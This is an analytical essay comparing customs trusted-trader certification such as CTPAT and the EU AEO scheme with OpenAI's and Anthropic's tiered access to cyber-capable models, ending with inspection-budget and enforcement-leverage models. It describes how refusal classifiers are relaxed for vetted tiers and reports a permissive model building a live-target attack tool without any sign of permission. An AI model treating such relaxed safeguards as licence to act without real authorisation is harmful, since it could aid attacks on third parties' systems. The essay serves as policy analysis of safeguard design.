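# Lessons from trusted-trader certification for tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities

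## Trusted-trader certification and tiered AI access in outline

A trusted-trader scheme is a voluntary programme in which a customs agency certifies firms as low-risk and gives them easier treatment at the border, especially fewer inspections. Internationally, a certified firm is called an authorized economic operator (AEO). The United States calls its scheme the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). The European Union, Japan, China and many others have their own schemes.

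AI developers have begun to sort their users in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, vet some users and then let them use models for tasks, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, that the same models refuse to do for everyone else. Each level of permission is called an access tier. Customs agencies have sorted firms this way for more than two decades, under public laws and the scrutiny of auditors, so there is a record of what happens to such a scheme once it has thousands of members.

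### Why customs agencies score risk

On an average day in fiscal year 2024, more than 88,500 truck, rail and sea containers entered the United States through 328 ports of entry, according to *U.S. Ports of Entry* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Small parcels added 3.8 million low-value shipments a day that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall*. If one officer could unpack, check and repack a container in a working day, inspecting every container would take more than 88,500 officers a day, and trucks and ships would have to wait while they worked.

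Scanning machines are faster than officers, but they have not solved the problem. A provision that Congress passed in 2007, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, bars any sea container from the country unless imaging and radiation equipment has scanned it at a foreign port before loading. The deadline was July 2012, but the provision lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone it for two years at a time wherever at least two of six conditions hold, including too many false alarms, ports with no room for the equipment, and serious delays to trade. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that full compliance would cost between $12 billion and $32 billion over a decade, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning*, which also reported that nobody had yet acted on the mandate. Land borders have the same problem on a smaller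 scale. GAO found that 52 of the 153 large scanners planned for them were fully operational by February 2025.

Customs agencies therefore choose which containers to inspect. US law requires screening of every sea container that arrives from abroad, which means examining data about the container without opening it. The law requires a scan or search only of containers that screening marks as high-risk. According to GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), carriers must send electronic details of sea cargo to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs CTPAT, 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Importers must file further details, such as the country of origin, by the same deadline. CBP's Automated Targeting System then compares these details with law-enforcement and intelligence records and applies a set of rules to give each shipment a risk score. A higher score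 makes an inspection more likely, but officers can also open low-scoring shipments for any reason they think necessary.

A trusted-trader scheme adds the shipper's identity to this calculation. Karlsson writes in *Back to the future of Customs* that early risk systems mostly scored goods and procedures, one transaction at a time, and left out the people who commit fraud. Once agencies began to score firms, they could identify safe firms as well as risky ones, and spending less time on the safe ones left more officers for the rest. Karlsson concedes that this was awkward for democracies, whose laws generally promise traders equal treatment. He answers that certified firms obey the same rules as everyone else and that only the method of checking differs, because the agency examines a firm's systems and relies less on opening its boxes.

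### From September 2001 to a worldwide standard

Trusted-trader programmes are older than the attacks that made them popular. By Karlsson's account, Sweden and a few other countries began to develop them in the 1980s, and by 2000 Sweden, the Netherlands and Canada were working on them together. These early programmes were meant to cover all customs risks, including unpaid duties and faulty paperwork.

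After 11 September 2001 the main worry became a weapon hidden in a container. A shipment passes from factory to trucker to warehouse to port to ship, and somebody could tamper with it at every handover, mostly in places where American officers have no authority. CTPAT, which CBP dates to November 2001, was one response. It offered firms lighter treatment at the border if they secured their own supply chains and pressed their business partners to do the same. Karlsson presents it as an outgrowth of Swedish work with the United States. He is an advocate of these schemes, but the programme began within three months of the attacks, which fits the view that the idea already existed. Congress gave the programme a basis in statute almost five years later, in the SAFE Port Act of October 2006.

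The World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs agencies, followed in 2005 with the SAFE Framework of Standards, which set common terms for cooperation between customs and business. The European Commission dates the organisation's AEO programme to 2007. The EU's own scheme started in 2008 and is now governed by the Union Customs Code, most of which has applied since May 2016. According to the World Customs Organization's *AEO Compendium*, 169 of its 182 members had signed letters committing them to the framework by July 2018.

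### One importer's path through CTPAT

A hypothetical Ohio firm that imports furniture from Vietnam can apply to CTPAT, because the U.S. Code opens the program to importers, customs brokers, freight forwarders, carriers and other firms in the international supply chain. Applying is voluntary. If the firm stays out, its furniture still enters the country, with the ordinary chance of inspection.

To apply, the firm must show a history of moving cargo internationally, assess its own supply chain against CBP's security criteria, and put the required measures in place. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) lists twelve groups of criteria. Most call for written procedures for tasks such as issuing and controlling the high-security seals on containers, screening job applicants, and checking business partners for signs of money laundering or terrorist funding. A few call for physical measures, such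 as barriers around cargo storage areas. The firm submits documents to show that it complies.

A CBP supply chain security specialist then vets the firm's file, and the law also calls for a background investigation. CBP is supposed to finish within 90 days where practicable. If the firm passes, it becomes a Tier 1 member, which CBP calls *certified*. CBP has by then reviewed documents but may not have visited the firm's facilities, so the law keeps the benefit small. The firm's risk score may fall by no more than 20 percent of the threshold above which CBP treats a shipment as high-risk. If the threshold were 100, for example, the score could fall by at most 20 points. A shipment that would have scored 115 could drop to 95 and no longer be treated as high-risk, but one that would have scored 130 would still be above the threshold.

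Validation is the check that the firm really does what its application describes. A specialist visits in person, and the law requires assessments at appropriate foreign locations too, which for this firm could mean the factory in Vietnam. CBP should complete the validation within a year of certification, again only where practicable. A firm that passes moves to Tier 2, *validated*, and can expect lower scores, fewer examinations, and priority when CBP does decide to search its cargo. Tier 3, *exceeding*, is for members whose practices go beyond the minimum, for example because they send CBP extra data before loading or fit security devices to their containers. They can receive a further cut in their scores and quicker release of their cargo even when the government has raised the threat level. (CBP uses the three names for every kind of member except importers, whom it places simply in Tier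 1, 2 or 3. The Ohio firm would not hear itself called "exceeding".)

Beyond the score, members can use faster lanes at land crossings, get quicker unloading at seaports, and call a specialist at CBP. Some foreign customs agencies also treat them as low-risk under mutual recognition agreements, in which one certifier accepts members vetted by another.

CBP must revalidate each member at least every four years. Between validations, it watches for security incidents, mainly by searching its records of seized property every day. If officers find drugs in one of the furniture containers, a specialist is supposed to review the case, perhaps ask for documents or visit the site, and then decide whether the firm keeps its status. The law gives the head of CBP wide discretion to withdraw some or all benefits from a member that falls short of the requirements, but CBP must suspend or expel a member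 that knowingly gives false information during validation. The firm can appeal to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days, or within 30 days if the case involves false information, and the Secretary has 180 days to decide. GAO reported in January 2026 that CBP had used these powers inconsistently.

### The two European authorisations, and the size of the schemes

CTPAT's minimum criteria are about security, whereas the EU has two authorisations, and a firm can hold both. The authorisation for customs simplification (AEOC) gives a firm easier access to simplified customs procedures, and the one for security and safety (AEOS) gives it lighter security formalities when goods enter or leave the Union. For either, a firm must be established in the EU, have a good record on customs and tax rules, keep proper records and be solvent. It must also show professional competence for AEOC, and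 have secure premises and procedures for AEOS. Holders of either authorisation are entitled to fewer controls, but only AEOS holders can benefit from mutual recognition abroad. National customs agencies vet applicants, and a decision taken in one member state counts in all the others. A weak check in one country therefore affects every member state, a problem CBP does not have inside the United States.

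By August 2025 CTPAT had almost 11,000 members. Importers made up 30 percent of them, truckers on the Canadian border 18 percent, and foreign manufacturers another 18 percent. According to CTPAT's own figures, members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023. CBP ran the program on $40.5 million a year and had 157 staff working on it in July 2025, about one for every 70 members.

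The EU scheme is larger. *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* (2023), the Croatian edition of a European Court of Auditors audit of the programme, reports that valid authorisations rose from 512 in 2008 to a peak of 18,870 in 2020 and stood at 18,210 in 2022. Authorised firms were involved in 74 percent of EU imports and 83 percent of exports in 2020. These shares are not comparable with the American one, which measures the value of members' cargo, because they count all trade in which an authorised firm was involved, possibly only as the carrier or broker. Still, membership in both places is closer to the norm in large-scale trade than to a privilege for a few.

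The World Customs Organization's *Authorized Economic Operator Programme*, a running count with figures up to 2026, lists 92 programmes in operation and 7 under development worldwide. The number in operation was 77 in 2018 and, according to Freight News, 97 in 2020. It is unclear whether the drop since then reflects closed programmes or a change in how the organisation counts them. Agreements between programmes have continued to increase, from 87 bilateral ones in 2020 to 126.

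### Hazardous capabilities and the dual-use problem

A hazardous capability is a model ability that could help cause serious harm. Examples include guiding someone through laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen and writing a working exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed.

These abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same help serves protection and attack. A hospital's security team that learns of a flaw in its patient-record software may ask a model for an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and later to test the repair. A criminal who wants to hold the hospital to ransom may ask for the same exploit in the same words. The two differ in whether they have permission to test the system and in what they do with the code afterwards, but the model can't tell either from the request. It can ask, but anyone can claim to work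 for the hospital. In biology, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may both want to know which mutations help a virus infect human cells.

Refusing all such requests would be simple, but it would deny the tool to the security team, while an attacker might still get by with a less careful developer's model or with ordinary skill. Answering everyone would give the tool to the attacker as well. By vetting users, a developer tries to avoid both problems, relying on evidence from outside the conversation such as an identity document, an employer, or a record of earlier work. Customs agencies took the same step when they began to score firms as well as goods.

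The resemblance is limited. Customs officers can usually tell what is in a container by opening it, but there are far too many to open. A developer can have software read every request, but the text may not reveal what the user intends. A CTPAT member gets fewer inspections, whereas a member of an access tier gets more permissive behaviour from the model, and the developer need not watch that member any less closely. An honest importer mistakenly left out of the scheme waits longer at the port, while an honest defender left out of the tier is refused help.

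Some failures of the older schemes look hard for any certifier to avoid, and an AI access tier may repeat them. For example, CBP learns what a firm is like during the week of a validation visit, but may not visit again for four years. Other failures may come from how one agency works, and the designers of an AI tier could avoid them. CBP staff, for example, have copied incidents involving members into a spreadsheet by hand, which a company that already logs its users' requests would not need to do.

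## How AI developers vet users for hazardous capabilities

OpenAI began vetting cybersecurity users in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April. By December, each company had at least three levels of permission and had rewritten its rules more than once.

An access tier changes how often a model refuses requests, and a refusal can come from either of two layers. The developer trains the model to decline some requests, and it may also run a classifier, which is separate software that scans requests and blocks those that look dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes both layers. For a trusted user, a developer can relax the classifier on that user's account or supply a version of the model trained to decline less often. OpenAI does both, and its test results suggest that the choice between them matters a great deal.

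### Trusted Access for Cyber, February to May 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. It did so because filters meant to stop intruders had also hindered people trying to secure their own code. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer of these obstacles. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits aimed at teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

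On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Members of the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with additional training for security work. It could, for example, help an analyst take apart a compiled program to look for malware without the source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers received this model, so the figure of "thousands" covers the whole programme, not just those who could use its most permissive model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations and said that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

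OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes, with examples, the three levels of access that the company set out on 7 May. Everyone gets the default version of GPT-5.5, which has standard safeguards but still helps with ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code for mistakes and patching them.

GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access is the same model with fewer classifier refusals. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, whose work includes ranking newly found flaws by urgency, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, and checking that patches work. Safeguards at this level still block credential theft, techniques for hiding inside a system or keeping access to it, malware deployment, and attacks on other people's systems.

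GPT-5.5-Cyber was the most permissive of the three. OpenAI offered it as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, who had to accept stronger verification and tighter control of their accounts. Its intended uses included penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with the owner's permission, and red teaming, which simulates a whole attack. OpenAI said it had trained the preview mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

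OpenAI compared the access levels by giving the same requests to more than one of them. It first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in a web framework, along with a documentation file. Default GPT-5.5 either triggered a cybersecurity risk warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it by breaking into a practice server.

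GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead with the request to attack a live address even though nothing in the request showed that the user had permission. At that access level, protection against misuse therefore has to come mostly from outside the conversation, through the choice of members, the limits on what OpenAI has approved them to do, and the monitoring of what they do.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

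Over the summer OpenAI made Trusted Access part of Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a larger change on 10 August, when the company replaced its May access levels with two named tiers above the default. Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red added the specialised cyber models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

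OpenAI was trying to make one model refuse less only days after saying it was delaying another, Astra, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At the time, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

OpenAI measured refusals by compiling requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counting how often each model completed them.

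| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference in this test, because the model's training led it to decline these requests anyway. Blue may still be useful, since OpenAI picked requests well beyond the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, and the test measured whether a model would respond, not how good its response was. But the result suggests that almost all of the most hazardous behaviour requires Red access, and that wrongly admitting someone to Red would be a much more serious mistake than wrongly admitting them to Blue. CBP applies similar reasoning in CTPAT, keeping the benefit small for firms it has not yet visited.

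Red also began to differ in capability as well as permissiveness, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI's researchers used it to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker unauthorized privileges.

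On 5 November the company added another level of access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get the model at first, because of concern that it could greatly help cyberattackers.

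Under OpenAI's rules as of the end of November, what a member gets depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It has no effect on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where a user needs Red for fewer refusals. Every organisation with Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified.

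This makes the benefit less stable than customs benefits. Suppose a freelance researcher obtained Blue in August, which let her use GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that OpenAI was offering to defenders, without its classifiers. In November her approval was still valid and she had done nothing wrong, but on GPT-6.2 Astra she faced the same safeguards as an unvetted user. An AI member's access becomes more dangerous when the model improves, whereas a CTPAT member's shipments don't become more dangerous when a new kind of ship comes into service. The developer therefore has to decide again with each release how much to rely on its earlier vetting.

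She could not solve this by applying for Red, either. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. Under the November rules, only businesses can apply for Red, although some individuals may hold it as an exception. Blue is still open to individuals aged 18 or over, companies applying through an administrator, and governments, which have their own application route. Being a paying customer does not guarantee admission. Members may use their access only for internal work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell it or build it into products for customers. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them and the user, or the software that sends the request, turns them on.

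OpenAI has separate arrangements for security companies that serve other organisations. Its partner programme includes Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC. The company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for defenders such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits, according to OpenAI's page for the programme.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

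Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. About 40 organisations were getting access at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the aim was to let them prepare their defences. Anthropic warned that the model could power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

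Security professionals outside this circle could apply to the Cyber Verification Program instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the original application form, invited people to apply if Claude was blocking work they believed was legitimate. Anthropic could then relax the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for them, but it did not offer them Mythos.

On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It declined to name the new members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the two months since April lobbying Anthropic for access, and that the company was still working on a formal programme to decide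 who would get its next models. During those two months, outsiders had no ordinary way to apply for Mythos, whereas CTPAT's criteria were published for any importer to read.

This approach led to the release of Claude Fable 5, a general model with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for selected users. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that its safeguards would also catch some legitimate security work. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would bring the model to partners' defence tools. A company could now benefit from a restricted model through a product, without joining Glasswing.

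### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older verification programme into one scheme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The tiers differ in how much the classifiers block. All three include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says they will include new models as well. That promise is generous, because Anthropic is making it before it knows how dangerous those models will be. OpenAI makes no such promise. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw a member's access.

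The Defense tier covers work such as responding to an attack and analysing malware. Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting security flaws can apply, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The Red Team tier adds penetration testing and red teaming, and is open only to organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reserves it for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems that lives or economies depend on, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfer systems.

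Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows individuals on paid plans to apply only for the Defense tier. A later version of the rules allows organisations that use Claude through its API or an enterprise plan to apply for any tier, but limits smaller team plans to Defense. Each organisation files one application, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier that the evidence supports. A firm could therefore start in the Red Team tier, whereas every CTPAT member starts in the lowest tier and moves up only after a validation.

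Anthropic says it may reject an organisation whose main business is not defensive or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers the legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Customs agencies consider whether a firm's partners might slip something into its cargo, but Anthropic also has to consider whether an applicant's own government might take the access it has granted. Anthropic is more cautious when reviewing firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

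The scheme covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use its access for clients must register each service separately. Anthropic has not yet opened applications for products that clients would operate themselves.

Between April and October, Anthropic also shifted from restricting access to a model to restricting what users could do with it. In April, only about 40 organisations could use its restricted model. By October, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic described as its most capable cyber model yet, was on general sale with classifiers that blocked most cyber work. Individual researchers who passed verification could use Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model restricted in April. Blocking certain uses instead of withholding the model lets many more people benefit from its other abilities, but the classifiers must work, because anyone who can get past them already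 has access to the capable model.

The programmes compare as follows. "Fewer refusals" is relative to what the same developer's models do for everyone else.

| Programme or tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | How many | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Goal for Trusted Access in April: thousands of people, hundreds of teams | OpenAI |
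| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses; individuals only by exception | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6-Cyber | No count in the rules | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with separate approval | OpenAI's newest cyber model | A small number at launch | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (April to October) | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Mythos models | About 40 in April, about 200 in June | Anthropic |
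| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals on paid plans, organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and similar work | No count in the rules | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Also penetration testing and red teaming | No count in the rules | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that may test safety-critical systems | Fewest restrictions | A small group, plus Glasswing's members | Anthropic with the US government |

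All of these are cybersecurity programmes. OpenAI had announced something similar for biology when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, saying that vetted customers in the life sciences and biodefence would be able to get a less restricted version.

### Broad access or a small circle

In April the two companies disagreed about who should get these capabilities first. OpenAI announced its expansion a week after Glasswing. Axios reported that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

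OpenAI argued that no company can sensibly decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted clear criteria for access, such as proof of identity, to be applied by software over time, so that a small team would have the same chance as a famous one. It also thought that waiting would not protect anyone, because attackers were already experimenting with existing models and people had found ways to get more out of those models by letting them work for longer. In February OpenAI had said that many capable models would soon be widely available from other developers, including models that anyone can download, and on this view a narrow release mostly keeps the tool from honest people.

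Anthropic argued that software makers should get access first so that they can find and repair flaws in their products before attackers have a comparable model. Starting with companies such as Apple and Microsoft makes sense because a repair to their software protects everyone who uses it. A small group is also easier to vet, and each new member adds another place from which access could leak. The weakness is that many organisations, such as a water utility with its own decades-old control system, run software that no Glasswing member makes, and repairs to members' products don't fix flaws in that software.

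The value of restricting access therefore depends largely on how long the head start lasts. If attackers would need two years to get an equivalent model, a few dozen large software makers could do a lot of good in that time. If they would need three months, the organisations left out would face the new attacks without the new tools. Anthropic seems to have moved close to the shorter estimate. When it widened Glasswing in June, it warned that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner", according to the trade publication IDM. OpenAI had made a similar argument in February.

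Glasswing's results support part of Anthropic's case by showing that a small group of well-placed members can find many vulnerabilities. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. However, there is no comparison group, and a larger group might have found more. Finding flaws is also only the first step in reducing risk. In October, when Anthropic (2026) announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects, it acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

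The companies were also closer in practice than their arguments suggested. Both had a wide tier for modest permissions and a narrow one for dangerous permissions, and their real disagreement was over how narrow the top tier should be. OpenAI's thousands of users and Anthropic's 40 organisations belong to different tiers. Most of OpenAI's thousands were going to get an ordinary model with fewer refusals, which is roughly what Anthropic offered through its verification form. OpenAI's most permissive model went to a limited group, as Mythos did.

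Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have each moved towards the other's approach. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals, while OpenAI has closed Red to new individual applicants and requires further approval for its strongest cyber model. This is probably because the models became more capable. In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive model, was hardly more capable than the public one. Broad access is easier to defend in that case than when the company fears how the model could be misused.

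OpenAI also still relies on discretion. The factors it weighs include the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Unlike an identity check, which is more or less objective, this criterion requires a judgement about the applicant's importance, and it probably favours large security vendors over a two-person team at a rural hospital. That is hard to reconcile with the April promise to avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access. The subsidies for small defenders may offset some of this disadvantage, but they don't help applicants OpenAI has turned down.

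### The government's part

In customs the certifier is the state. In the AI schemes a private company writes the criteria and makes most of the decisions.

The exception is Anthropic's Specialized tier, where the company reviews every new organisation in depth together with the US government. Glasswing's members move into this tier without a new approval for current models, so most of the tier's first members probably got in because Anthropic had already chosen them. In its published rules, Anthropic does not name an agency or say whether the government can veto an applicant. It says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A European grid operator that wants the least restricted version of Claude may therefore depend in part on the opinion of American officials, even though its own government has no stated role.

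OpenAI's rules give governments no comparable role. OpenAI reviews the requests itself, and governments take part as applicants. According to Axios, the company was not offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies in April, although it told reporters that discussions were under way. By the autumn, it had offered states and utilities affected by attacks on American water systems up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It also planned to extend its support for public-sector cyber defenders to partner countries.

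## When checking trusted members less makes a system safer

Customs agencies usually defend trusted lanes as Karlsson does, by arguing that time saved on safe firms can go to riskier ones. Inspectors find less in an hour on low-risk traffic than in an hour on high-risk traffic, so an agency with a fixed budget catches more by shifting hours to the high-risk traffic. Widdowson, Blegen and colleagues, in *Review of accredited operator schemes*, describe trusted-trader schemes as a way to shrink the "risk pie", on the premise that firms with a good record need less scrutiny than firms with a bad one.

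The argument holds only if trusted status predicts risk and few adversaries can obtain it. Researchers who study airports have quantified both conditions.

### What a fixed inspection budget can gain

Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, modelled a programme that gives vetted air passengers lighter screening. They held total screening effort constant, so whatever the trusted line gave up went to the public line. To link effort to detection they borrowed a formula from the theory of search:

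$$P = 1 - e^{-r}$$

Here *r* is the effort spent on one traveller and *P* is the chance of detecting an attacker. *P* rises steeply with *r* and then flattens, because a screener finds more in the first minute of examining an X-ray image than in the tenth.

Suppose screening catches 60% of attackers. Half of all travellers then become trusted, and the agency halves the effort it spends on each of them and moves the savings to the public line. Detection falls to about 37% in the trusted line and rises to about 75% in the public line. If every attacker is still in the public line, the agency's overall detection rate also rises to about 75%. If it cuts screening of trusted travellers by three-quarters instead of half, that rate reaches 80%.

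But if status has nothing to do with risk, half the attackers will be in each line, and the agency will catch only about 56 in 100, fewer than before. Because the curve flattens, moving effort from the trusted line to the public line loses more detection in the first than it adds in the second. With these numbers, the programme helps as long as fewer than about 39% of attackers are in the trusted line, so certification can let in a good many attackers and still be useful. It can also help without improving anybody's behaviour, provided the firms that join were already more compliant, as some customs evidence suggests.

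Jackson and colleagues then let attackers apply for trusted status. In their intermediate case, ordinary screening stops 80 of 100 attackers, and a background check rejects 70% of the attackers who apply and 20% of honest applicants. The table shows how many attackers still get through when the agency picks the best possible cut in screening. Without a programme, 20 get through.

| Share of the public applying | No attackers apply | A quarter of attackers apply | All attackers apply |
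|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 19.6 |

An entry of 20.0 means that any cut in checks on trusted members would make things worse, so the agency should screen everybody equally. How many honest travellers join makes a large difference, because each one frees some screening effort to use elsewhere. The quality of the background check matters most when many attackers apply. If the check rejects 90% of those attackers, the figure in the bottom right corner falls from 19.6 to 13.3.

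These are best-case figures. An agency can't know what share of attackers will apply, and in several of the intermediate cases, cutting screening too far lets more attackers through than having no programme. Deeper cuts also make the trusted line more attractive to both attackers and honest travellers. Jackson and colleagues never let screening of trusted travellers fall below a quarter of its normal level, partly because an attacker could trick or threaten an honest member into carrying a weapon. They admit the exact floor is arbitrary.

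The gains also disappear if the agency keeps the savings. According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), security can improve even if some attackers get into the programme, but only if the freed resources go into screening everyone else. A customs agency may have good reasons to use a trusted lane to save money or speed up trade, but it shouldn't expect to catch more smugglers that way.

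The effect seems small in one real programme. Schneier (2016), in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*, quotes a study of PreCheck, the lighter screening that the US Transportation Security Administration gives to vetted passengers. PreCheck improved risk reduction under most realistic assumptions, perhaps by up to 1%, and worsened it by about 0.1% under the worst assumptions. The larger benefits were shorter queues and lower costs.

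### Harrington's two groups

So far, every attacker has intended to attack from the start. But most firms that break customs rules probably do so when it is profitable, so the certifier can change their behavior as well as screen them.

The economist Winston Harrington proposed a way of doing this in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). He wanted to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though, according to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying.

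*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets out Harrington's model and tests it in a laboratory. The regulator divides firms into a light group, with rare inspections and small fines, and a heavy group, with more frequent inspections and larger fines. Inspections always reveal whether a firm is complying. The regulator always moves a firm caught cheating in the light group to the heavy group. It returns a firm found complying in the heavy group to the light group with some fixed probability. Firms know these rules and minimise their costs over an indefinite future.

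In one version of the experiment, complying cost 200 per period. Firms in the light group had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, for an expected fine of 10. Firms in the heavy group had a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, for an expected fine of 150. A firm that looked only one period ahead would cheat in either group, since both expected fines were less than the cost of complying.

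A firm that looks further ahead complies in the heavy group, even though the expected fine is less than the cost of complying, because compliance can return it to the light group. Economists call this effect leverage. Each period the firm complies, it has a 45% chance of returning to the light group (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of return if inspected), where cheating has an expected cost of 10. If each period's costs are weighted at 90% of those of the period before, cheating forever from the heavy group costs 1,500. Complying until release, and again after any later demotion, costs about 877.

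In Harrington's model, demotion works by moving cheating firms into the more heavily checked group, where the hope of promotion keeps them complying. The threat of demotion doesn't deter cheating in the light group. A firm there complies only if compliance costs less than the expected fine of 10, exactly as if demotion didn't exist, and the firm in the example cheats whenever it is in that group. The threat has no effect because the worst a demoted firm has to do is pay 200 a period to comply, which it would have paid anyway had it complied all along.

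The regulator has to move firms both into and out of the heavy group often enough. Over the long run, the firm in the example spends about 31% of its time in the heavy group, where it complies. If the regulator demoted the firm only one in ten times it caught it cheating, that share would fall to about 4%, and the firm would cheat almost all the time. If instead a clean inspection gave the firm only a 10% chance of leaving the heavy group, complying until release would cost about 1,737. Cheating forever would cost 1,500, so the firm would never comply.

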